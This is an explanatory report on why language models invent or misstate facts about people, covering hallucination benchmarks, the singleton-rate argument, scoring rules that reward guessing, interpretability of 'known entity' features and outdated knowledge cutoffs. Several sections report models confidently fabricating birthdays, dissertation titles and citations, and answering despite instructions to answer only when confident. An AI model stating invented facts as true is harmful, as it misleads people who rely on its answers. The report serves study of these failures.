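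The task also encouraged invention, because models with almost no information about her had to write a personal anecdote for every day of the year. Its failure rate is therefore weak evidence of how often an ordinary profile is wrong. A more useful finding is that the failure rate fell from 100% to 83.3% when Renze gave newer models excerpts from her records, though most scenes still lacked support. Nearly all the anecdotes that passed in the original book were public career facts or stories she had told in public for years.

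### Why an accurate model can still guess

The most current public results come from a test that isn't about people. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 difficult questions on business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, with the help of a question-writing program. Each has a short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. The models have no web access, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. A grading model sorts the replies into correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a), which gives three scores:

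Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is based only on the questions a model didn't get right, and measures how often it guessed wrong instead of declining to answer. A model that answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, gets eight wrong and declines two has a hallucination rate of 80%, although it got only 8% of the questions wrong.

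In the 2025 results, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39% each, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64% respectively. That means GPT-5 gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than it got right. Claude 4.1 Opus was less accurate, at 36%, but had the best net score because it guessed less.

Accuracy treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike, so guessing can only raise it. The October 2026 results show the same split among much stronger models. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of questions, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon the highest net score. The published scores imply roughly this pattern of answers:

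| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 |
| Wrong | 22 | 5 |
| Partly correct or declined | 10 | 36 |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | about 69% | 11% |

Fable gives more correct answers than Carbon, but nearly a quarter of its definite answers are wrong, compared with fewer than a tenth of Carbon's. Fable's extra correct answers may be worth having if the reader will check everything anyway, but Carbon's blanks are safer in a database that nobody will check.

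However, a model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. On the earlier set of questions, the lowest rate listed on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page is 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that presumably declined to answer almost everything it didn't know. In the October results, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. Scores from the two sets aren't comparable, because the revision removed questions that had become too easy, and most models now score lower.

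For profiles, these results mainly indicate which models tend to guess. Even this tendency may not fully carry over, because people who ask for a biography rarely tell the model that leaving out a fact is better than getting it wrong.

### Which figures can be compared

GPT-5's reasoning version appears in enough tests to show how far the method alone can move the result.

| Test | Web access for the model | Share of what | Wrong |
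|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore biographies | Yes | Claims | 1.0% |
| FActScore biographies | No | Claims | 3.7% |
| ChatGPT-style prompts, GPT-5 card | Yes | Claims | 4.5% |
| SimpleQA | No | All questions | 40% |
| AA-Omniscience, 2025 | No | Questions not answered correctly | 81% |

GPT-5's result in a row can fairly be compared with that of another model that took the same test under the same settings, but differences between rows are due more to the tests than to the model.

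The gap between 3.7% on biographies and 40% on SimpleQA matters most for reference data. The model worked from memory in both cases, but in a biography it can choose which facts to mention and leave out uncertain ones, whereas SimpleQA has set questions that were chosen to be hard. A directory with fixed fields for birth year, birthplace, doctorate and first job also dictates which facts the model must give. Its error rate could well be higher than the biography tests suggest, though not necessarily near 40%, because a birth year is usually easier than a SimpleQA question.

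Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*, an extract from a *Nature* article, cites the researcher Akari Asai, who found that GPT-5 without internet access got 39% of academic citations wrong. The list of publications in a researcher's profile may therefore be much less reliable than the rest of it.

These rates also depend on when the models were tested, because a model that answers from memory makes more outdated claims as time passes.

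## Why do models invent facts about people instead of saying they do not know?

Models could avoid many of these errors by leaving out what they don't know, but they often guess instead. In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of the group, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a plausible but incorrect title and the wrong year, and two also named the wrong university.

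Kalai and his colleagues trace invented facts to two stages of a model's development. Training on text leads a model to fill in details it had no chance to learn, and the tests developers use afterwards give higher scores to models that guess. Other researchers have looked inside models for the mechanism that determines whether a model answers or says "I don't know".

### Facts that follow no pattern

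Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text, and a model that predicts text well can still get facts wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard is useful if it suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but a program that writes such sentences unaided will describe lunches that never took place, because no rule determines who ate what. Kalai and Vempala call these facts arbitrary, and contrast them with systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which a model can work out from a rule it has learned. A birthday is arbitrary, so a model can state it reliably only if it has memorised it.

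Their argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the pieces of information it produces with a given probability turn up about that often in real text. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration. If a model consistently gave too much probability to one group of statements, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions.

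Suppose that the birthday of Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, appears nowhere in a model's training data, and the model has to continue the words "Ilse Varnholt was born on". In ordinary text a date nearly always follows "was born on", so a calibrated model writes a date. It is unlikely to write "I don't know", which would be true but rarely appears at that point in a biography. Nothing in the training data favors any of the 365 possible dates, so the model will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

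### The singleton rate

How often a model invents a birthday depends on how many birthdays are missing from its training data, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and Vempala estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of a sample made up of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be one the sample doesn't contain.

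For birthdays, this share is the singleton rate. If a training set contains N statements of somebody's birthday, and S of them concern a person whose birthday appears only once,

singleton rate = S / N

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, so a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. In a set of 1,000 birthday statements, for instance, 800 might concern fifty famous people and the other 200 might each concern a different person. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements whose fact appears only once, is then 200/1,000, or 20%. About 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would therefore concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen and can only guess.

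The predicted errors concern people who never appear in the training data; the model could in principle memorise the 200 birthdays it saw once. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, 200 of the 250 people, or 80%, appear only once. The estimate applies to requests that mention people as often as the training text does, so it mostly covers requests about famous people. Someone who asks about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them should expect more errors.

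The exact result includes some corrections. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday) and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. With 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the corrections take off about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum falls from 20% to 18%. With only a million statements it falls to about 8%, so the simple version of the rule holds only for very large collections. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so the estimate is not unduly pessimistic.

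Their later work places this result inside a more general one. A model that writes only true statements must, in effect, be able to tell true statements from false ones. To make this precise, they imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods. The model's own probabilities serve as the marker: any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/W counts as "true". The rate at which the model writes errors then satisfies

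error rate ≥ 2 × (share of the test marked wrongly) − V/W − δ

where V is the number of acceptable answers. For Varnholt's birthday there are two, the right date and "I don't know". The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the marker calls every date false and gets the true half of the test wrong. The formula gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

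The general result covers more than missing facts, because anything that makes a model worse at judging whether statements are true also makes it worse at writing true ones. This matters for a researcher's publications. A book or article is normally listed on its author's website, in a CV, in several indexes and in other people's references, so the singleton rate for publications (the share that appear only once in the training data) should be low. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means the singleton rate explains errors in birthdays much better than errors in publication lists.

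### What the argument assumes

Most of the assumptions make the model's task easier. Kalai and colleagues assume that every statement in the training data is true, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that users ask the kinds of questions the training data contains. Relaxing these assumptions should raise the error rate, since real training data includes errors that a model can repeat.

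Assuming that answers are random can overstate how often a model will guess wrong, because facts about people are often partly predictable. A name can hint at a nationality and a decade of birth, and a seat in a national parliament usually implies citizenship. A model can guess such things with far better odds than the 1 in 365 for a birthday, so the argument is strongest for details such as exact dates, vote counts and dissertation titles.

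The most important assumption is that the model is calibrated. Kalai and Vempala warn that hallucination is not inevitable, despite the title of their paper. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, but it would predict text very badly. Developers can also give up some calibration in post-training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The singleton rate therefore explains why a pretrained model invents birthdays, but not why a finished product such as ChatGPT still does.

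Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model can avoid hallucinating just by being badly calibrated. They define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. Under the same basic assumptions about the world, a model that hallucinates must innovate, and a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, because false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training data doesn't indicate which unseen statements are true. One of the earlier bounds weakened as the training set grew, which left some hope that enough data would solve the problem, but Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on the size of the training set.

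However, their framework treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be true. A model that has read that Varnholt left parliament in 2019 can correctly write that she was not a member in 2020, even if no document contains that statement. The theorem applies mainly to new details for which the model has no evidence, such as a medal or a birthday, and much less to sentences that follow from what the model has read.

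A model that avoids such details will leave out true facts about little-known people, and measures of factual precision do not penalise these omissions. According to OpenAI's summary of *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) and related work, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some false statements or fail to produce the full range of true ones.

### Tests that reward guessing

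During post-training, a model could learn to say it does not know, but Kalai and colleagues argue in a 2025 OpenAI paper that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests score a blank the same as an error, so guessing a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while admitting ignorance has none. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring scale could still rank a seemingly fair answer with invented facts above an admission of ignorance.

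A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model that has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is more than zero only when

p > L / (1 + L)

When a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", the penalty for errors determines how sure a model should be before it answers. With no penalty, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. A penalty of 3 points raises that threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 points raises it to 90%.

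Results on SimpleQA show how much the scoring rule matters. o4-mini got 75% of the questions wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined to answer far more often, got only 26% wrong. The table shows both models' scores under different penalties.

| Penalty per error | Answer only if more than | o4-mini, points per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini, points per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
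| 0 | 0% sure | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | 50% sure | −51 | −4 |
| 3 | 75% sure | −201 | −56 |
| 9 | 90% sure | −651 | −212 |

o4-mini wins only if errors are nearly free. A penalty of about 0.04 points, or one point for every 25 errors, is enough to put the more cautious model ahead. But with a penalty of one point or more, a program that declined every question would beat them both.

Kalai and colleagues (2026) tested whether accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. They ran four leading models of late 2025 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. With the safeguard, each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and declined to answer if they didn't. The shares of wrong answers in this table were calculated from the scores in the paper.

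| Model | Correct, without and with safeguard | Wrong, without and with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

Three of the four models made about a third as many errors with the safeguard. All four also lost accuracy, so the safeguard would lower their scores on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, even though it would be an obvious improvement for reference data.

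This is good evidence that the incentive exists, but it doesn't show how much guessing the incentive causes. Developers decide what to reward in training, and they can look beyond a leaderboard's main score. Gemini 4 Carbon's results on AA-Omniscience show that a developer can produce a capable model that often declines to answer.

The same experiment also points to a problem that better scoring rules alone won't fix. When the researchers stated the rules in each question, the models declined to answer more often as the penalty for errors rose. Without the safeguard, though, all four still scored below zero when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, which means they answered questions they should have left blank. Either the models could not estimate how likely they were to be wrong, or they did not use that estimate when deciding whether to answer.

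### How a model recognises a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that some models carry an internal signal of whether they know a name. They studied two small Google models, the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. First they sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by asking each model about them. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

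They then examined the model's internal activity at the end of each name using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones, whatever the type of subject. One was active on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on an invented player, Wilson Brown. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the model's middle layers, so the model's activity reflects whether a name is familiar well before it produces an answer.

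The researchers changed these features to test whether they affect what the model writes, using random features as a comparison. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the 2-billion-parameter chat model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, and it also made the model decline to answer about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer produce the "unknown" signal, it declined far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature had a smaller average effect, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

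The researchers found the features in the pretrained-only version of the model, which had never learned to decline, so post-training apparently used an existing signal. The features also influence how the model retrieves facts. The parts of the model that retrieve details attend more to a name when it is familiar, and strengthening the "unknown" feature reduces that attention.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, described a similar mechanism in Anthropic's small commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which declines factual questions by default. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a group of features suppresses that default when the model has information about the subject, and the model answers. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* reports a test with an invented person named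 Michael Batkin. Claude declined to answer questions about him until the researchers artificially activated the signal for a familiar name, after which it began making things up.

The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the facts are missing, so the risk would be greatest for people who are neither famous nor unknown. A model that has seen Varnholt's name on a few conference programmes may recognise it and switch off its default refusal, even though it has no birth date to give. When Monperrus collected biographies of himself, several models recognised him but got details of his doctorate wrong. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because he didn't examine the models' internal activity.

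These findings may not apply directly to today's largest models. The effects in Ferrando and colleagues' work were already weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama than in the smallest model. The interventions were also strong, with the added signal about twice as large as the model's normal activity at that point. They show that such a feature can cause a refusal or an invention, but not how many ordinary errors it causes. Each test question also asked for only one fact, whereas a biography may need thirty. Even if the model correctly recognises the person, a signal about the name alone can't show which of those facts it lacks.

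A different feature may be more useful for predicting errors. In the chat version of a small Gemma model, Ferrando and colleagues found one that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. The feature could pick out the wrong answer from a pair with one right and one wrong about 73% of the time. This is clearly better than chance, but too unreliable for deciding which claims in a profile to keep. The model's own statements were less helpful. When the researchers asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a subject, it leaned towards "yes" even for unfamiliar subjects.

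### Learning biographies of invented people

Real training data is too large and messy to show when a model learns a particular fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore devised a set of artificial biographies in 2023, which Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues adapted in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) to follow learning from the start. A program created people with unique names and gave each a random birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject, employer and place of residence, so the model could not work out one fact from another. The program then wrote biographies by choosing one of several sentence patterns for each fact and shuffling the sentences. The researchers tested the model on wordings it had not seen for that person, so it could not succeed by repeating a memorised sentence.

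The model, a small one with 44 million parameters, learned in three stages:

1. It quickly learned the general distribution of answers. It could tell that a place name follows "is a native of" and which places are common, but it gave the same odds for everyone.
2. Its performance then stopped improving for a long time. The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.
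3. It began to link particular names to particular facts, and its accuracy rose.

During the plateau, the model was forming the connections it needs for recall, which carry information from a person's name to the place where the answer belongs. To test this, the researchers took the attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model draws on at each step, from a model that had already passed the plateau. They supplied these patterns to a new model trained from scratch, and it had no plateau.

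As soon as the model could recall facts about individuals, it also made overconfident predictions about people who were not in its training data. The same mechanism probably produces both. In the second stage, an unfamiliar name has little effect on the model's prediction, and the model spreads its probability across all the universities in the data. Once it has learned to predict specific universities from names, it does the same for unfamiliar names, and nothing in this training taught it to decline to answer.

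*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable change in models trained on real text. The researchers asked Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, for lists of facts at different points in its training. Early on, it mostly repeated the same few items. With more training, it gave more correct answers and also more invented ones. Size had a similar effect. When asked for works by people who did not exist, such as 25 manga by a fictitious artist, none of the Pythia models declined. Those with under a billion parameters filled about 15% of their lists with inventions, and the larger ones over 30%.

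These models are old, and asking for 25 items almost forces a model to invent some. But the result helps explain why errors in profiles are so hard to spot. When a weak model runs out of facts, it repeats itself, which any reader can notice, while a stronger one makes up something plausible.

Adding facts about new people after a model's main training also proved difficult. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training their model on biographies of new individuals, it quickly lost facts about the old ones. The OpenAI paper cites a related experiment by Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning a model on facts it had not already learned reduced hallucinations at first and then increased them. A developer who corrects one person's profile by training on the right facts could therefore damage other people's. But Zucchet and colleagues' model was tiny and its facts were random, so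 the damage may be smaller in a large model trained on old and new material together.

### Wrong answers about facts a model can state

These accounts all concern facts that a model lacks or names that it only half recognises. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, show that a model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly when the question is reworded. They took questions that a Gemma model and a Llama model had answered wrongly and asked each again in 30 other wordings that added no hints, using several sets of instructions and five randomness settings. If any version produced the right answer, they classed the error as a "semantic illusion". If none did, and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a "confabulation", meaning that the knowledge was probably absent or inaccessible.

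Kim and colleagues re-examined 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations. The reduction methods worked far better on errors that a new wording could fix than on confabulations, which were hard to correct even with outside information. The detection methods were best at flagging answers that already expressed doubt, where readers need the least help.

But a recovered answer doesn't always prove that the model knew the fact. Typically, only about 17% of the 30 rewordings recovered the right answer for Gemma, and 13% for Llama. A model guessing at random among six or seven plausible birth years for Varnholt would be right about that often. The researchers also point out a bias in the other direction, because some errors they classed as confabulations might disappear with a wording they did not try. The proportions are therefore uncertain, but the singleton rate cannot account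 for every confident error, because some concern facts that the model had learned.

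## Why are profiles out of date, even on facts the model has read?

Ilse Varnholt, the invented hydrologist, left her post as head of the regional water agency in March 2026. A model whose training data ends in January 2026 will still describe her as its head, because that data doesn't mention her departure. A model whose data runs to May may do the same, even though its data includes reports that she left. The data contains years of pages that describe her as the agency's head and only a few weeks of pages that describe her as its former head.

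Both profiles contain the same stale claim, but correcting the first requires giving the model new information, while the second model may already be able to give the right answer. Adding a date to the question might be enough to get it.

### Old copies in the training data

A stated knowledge cutoff gives one date for everything in the training data, which can mislead readers about any single source. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, defined a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version that the model matches most closely. They estimated it for Wikipedia in four steps:

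1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They ran the opening of each version through a model and calculated its perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They took the month with the lowest average as the effective cutoff.

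If a text has N words or word fragments, and the model gives the one at position i a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that gives every fragment a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. If the perplexity is lower for the 2019 version of a page than for the 2023 version, the model is better at reproducing the older text.

The gap can be large. The training data for RedPajama, a family of open models, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the models' perplexity was lowest for versions from mid-2019. Because the training data is public, Cheng and colleagues could look for the reason. More than 80% of the Wikipedia pages they found in it were versions from before 2023, mostly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. A crawl from 2023 can contain Wikipedia text from as early as 2016. Some of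 this older text comes from websites that republished Wikipedia articles, so excluding Wikipedia's own address doesn't remove it.

Developers try to delete duplicates, but their filters missed copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers. Each surviving copy gave the model another chance to learn the old version. Repeating a newer version had the opposite effect. Developers deliberately put three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020 into a dataset called the Pile, and models trained on it closely matched that month's version. Models trained on a deduplicated version of the Pile had an earlier effective cutoff.

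The result was different for New York Times articles. In the models Cheng and colleagues tested on them, perplexity began to rise in early 2020, around the time the training data ended. A news article is rarely changed after publication, so there are few older versions of it. The same model could therefore have read a news report of someone's appointment and still write a profile that follows an encyclopedia entry from years before.

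These models are now old, and the developers of the leading commercial models don't publish their training data, so nobody outside those companies can tell how large the gap is today. The method also compares whole passages, most of which stay the same from one month to the next, so it shows which version a model reproduces best, but not whether the model could state a particular newer fact. RedPajama was also trained on the 2023 articles, so it may be able to state facts that appear only in them.

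### How reliable are stated cutoffs?

Measuring perplexity requires access to a model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used questions instead in *LLMLagBench*. They had a language model draft about 8,400 questions from news reports published between 2021 and 2025, then selected by hand 1,713 that nobody could have answered before the events they asked about. One example asks for the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 2, and an algorithm searched for dates after which a model's scores fell sharply.

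| Model | Cutoff stated by developer | Cutoff stated by the model | Dates of measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
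| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The column with the models' own answers is the least reliable. A model has no record of its own training, so the date it gives is another generated claim, and a checker learns very little by asking a chatbot how recent its information is.

The developers' stated cutoff dates were better but not always right. For gpt-oss-120b, the measured drop came ten months before the stated cutoff. After that drop, the model declined to answer only 32% of the questions and usually failed on the rest. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, declined 95% after its second drop.

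A model that has learned to decline questions about recent events scores zero on them even if it has the information, so its measured cutoff may be too early.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that two drops, like those of Claude Sonnet 4, may correspond to separate stages of training. This is doubtful for the earlier drop, because they found one in the same two weeks of February 2023 for eleven models from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage at the same time. The questions may become harder at that point, or a source that many developers share may have changed. The later drops are better evidence of where a model's knowledge ends.

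A stated cutoff can also be too early. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model, whose stated cutoff was October, answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a possible visit. If it wasn't, the model had learned the date but didn't give it at first because of what it had learned about its own cutoff.

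Developers sometimes add an important fact to the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. According to Paleka and colleagues, the system prompt of Anthropic's Claude app reportedly named Donald Trump as the current US president and gave the date of his inauguration, which fell after the model's training cutoff. Developers don't do this for officials such as the head of a regional water agency, so a correct answer about the president is weak evidence that a chatbot is up to date on anyone else.

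### When the older fact wins

The second cause is harder to demonstrate, because researchers have to show that the model could have given the newer fact. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) collected 8,746 changes of office holder between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata, covering heads of state, heads of government, chief executives, chairpersons and head coaches. They tested four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters that had only been pretrained.

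For each change, they asked a plain question and a dated one, and compared the scores of the older and newer names. A name's score is the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gives to its parts, so a score closer to zero means a more likely name. They counted a conflict when three things were true:

- the older name scored higher on the plain question
- the newer name scored higher on the dated question
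- the newer name scored at least −3 on the dated question, which is about a 5% probability for each part of the name.

One of their records covers the handover from Nicolas Sarkozy to François Hollande as president of France in May 2012. The scores below are invented to show how the test works.

| Question | Sarkozy | Hollande |
|---|---|---|
| "Who is the head of state of France?" | −1.6 | −2.1 |
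| "As of 2013, who was the head of state of France?" | −2.3 | −0.9 |

Sarkozy scores higher than Hollande on the undated question, but Hollande scores higher on the dated one, with a score well above −3, so this is a conflict. If Hollande had scored −3.5 on the dated question, Hossain and colleagues would have treated the newer fact as missing from the model and excluded the record.

The requirement of at least −3 removed many records. For Llama 3.1 8B, 66% of records remained, or about 5,780, and 596 of those (10.3%) were conflicts. For the smallest model, only 28% remained, and 4.1% of those were conflicts. The other two models fell in between. Conflicts were most common for heads of state, at 6.6% to 23.5% of all their records depending on the model, although there were only 183 such records. Hossain and colleagues suspect that older facts prevail over newer ones because they appeared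 more often in the training data, but they tested this only indirectly.

Putting a short date such as "In 2013:" before the plain question made the newer name score higher in 61% to 81% of the conflicts. Asking for "the current, most up-to-date fact" did so in only 15% to 42%, because the word "current" doesn't specify a year that the model can link to particular text. The longer "As of 2013" question can't count as a remedy here, because a record only qualifies as a conflict if that question already works.

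The researchers also copied the model's internal activity at a single layer from the dated question into the plain one. At the most effective layer, this switched the preferred name in 72% to 85% of conflicts, which supports the idea that the newer fact was available all along. However, pushing the model's activity in a random direction also switched the name in 18% to 31% of conflicts, so some must have been close to ties.

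There are two reasons not to apply these percentages directly to profiles. First, the test only compares two names. When the models wrote freely, the date led them to give the newer name in just 1% to 15% of cases. Often they gave no name, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President."

Second, the newer name isn't always the current one. Emmanuel Macron succeeded Hollande in 2017, so neither Sarkozy nor Hollande is the right answer to the plain question today. A model that prefers Sarkozy to Hollande might still name Macron. The records include successive handovers of the same post, so this problem probably affects many of them. Across all the records, the models preferred the older name 53% to 54% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

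Better evidence about current assistants comes from Vietnam, which merged its 63 provinces into 34 in July 2025. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which province an old address now belongs to. Twenty of the models had learned about the merger, meaning that they answered at least half of the questions correctly when the question mentioned it. When the question didn't mention it, 14 of the 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised that share to as much as 100%.

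Putting today's date in the system prompt, where some chat services already put it, didn't work as well. Phan and Nguyen tried this in a follow-up with 80 addresses that left out the province. With reasoning turned off, 10 of the 12 models tested still named only the old province in 68% to 100% of their answers. A chatbot can therefore state today's date correctly and still give outdated facts.

The Vietnamese questions may exaggerate the problem, since they use the names of abolished districts, which can prompt answers based on the old map. Requests for profiles can also contain outdated claims, as when someone asks about "Ilse Varnholt, head of the regional water agency" after she has left the post. Still, the models tested on the Vietnamese questions were much larger and newer than those Hossain and colleagues used, they wrote free-form answers, and many of them had the newer fact but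 didn't use it.

### Sorting outdated answers by cause

*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) classifies answers by comparing three dates: when the model's training data ended, when someone new took the post, and the year the question is about. In the paper's example, A coached a football team until 2020 and B coached it until 2023, when C took over. The question is who coaches the team in 2026.

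| Training data ends | Model's answer | Category | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | C | Stable-correct | C had the job before the data ended and still has it. |
| 2024 | A or B | Anachronism | C was already the coach when the data ended. |
| 2022 | B | Obsolete-current | B was the coach when the data ended. |
| 2022 | A | Stale recall | A had already left when the data ended. |
| 2022 | D | Confabulation | No record lists D as a coach of the team. |

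Only B's name in the third row describes an error caused entirely by the cutoff. In an anachronism, the newer fact was old enough to be in the training data, so the model may have read it and still given an older one. In stale recall, the model couldn't have read about the latest change, but its answer was already out of date before that change.

The researchers asked six small open chat models 3,511 questions about 1,342 positions and company ownerships. The models' cutoffs ranged from September 2022 to June 2024. When asked who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, Llama-2-7B-Chat named Tom Wolf, who was governor when its data ended, instead of Josh Shapiro. When asked who coaches Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, it named Thomas Tuchel, who had left the club before the model's cutoff, instead of Luis Enrique.

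Answers like the one about Tuchel were common. The published counts for the six models add up to 850 answers that named a former holder of a post that had changed hands after the cutoff. In 454 of them, or 53%, the person named had left before the cutoff. An outdated profile can therefore be considerably older than the cutoff suggests. The counts don't show whether those models had an early effective cutoff or had read conflicting names and gave the older one.

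Another 2,139 answers matched nobody on record. Some were probably invented, but gaps in Wikidata or variant spellings of a name would also prevent a match.

### Can a model's internal activity reveal an outdated fact?

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity as it begins its answer to score how likely the fact is to have changed since the cutoff. They tested it on posts that weren't in its training data. All the questions were about years after the model's cutoff year, because otherwise the probe could have scored well just by detecting late dates in the questions.

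The probe's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. An AUROC of 0.90 means that the probe gives a randomly chosen changed fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one nine times out of ten, while 0.5 is no better than chance. The percentage of the probe's verdicts that are correct can differ from its AUROC, because it also depends on the threshold the user sets and how many facts have changed.

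Methods based on a model's confidence or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56. They failed because models often give outdated answers with high confidence. A typical confidence threshold missed 55% of the stale-recall answers, and 31% of those answers had higher confidence than the median correct answer. Repeating the question helps little when the model names the same former coach every time. Kalai and colleagues tested a safeguard that compares two answers to the same question, which would therefore probably catch more invented birthdays than outdated jobs.

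A model may seem to carry information about events after its training ended because it has learned signs that a change is likely, such as high turnover in a post or an approaching election. Two results are consistent with this. The probe did better on facts that appear more often alongside dates in a large collection of web text, with an AUROC of 0.945 for the top quarter and 0.782 for the bottom quarter. It also did worse on posts with no recorded change before the cutoff, with an AUROC of 0.777. Turnover can't be the whole explanation, because 0.777 is still well above chance.

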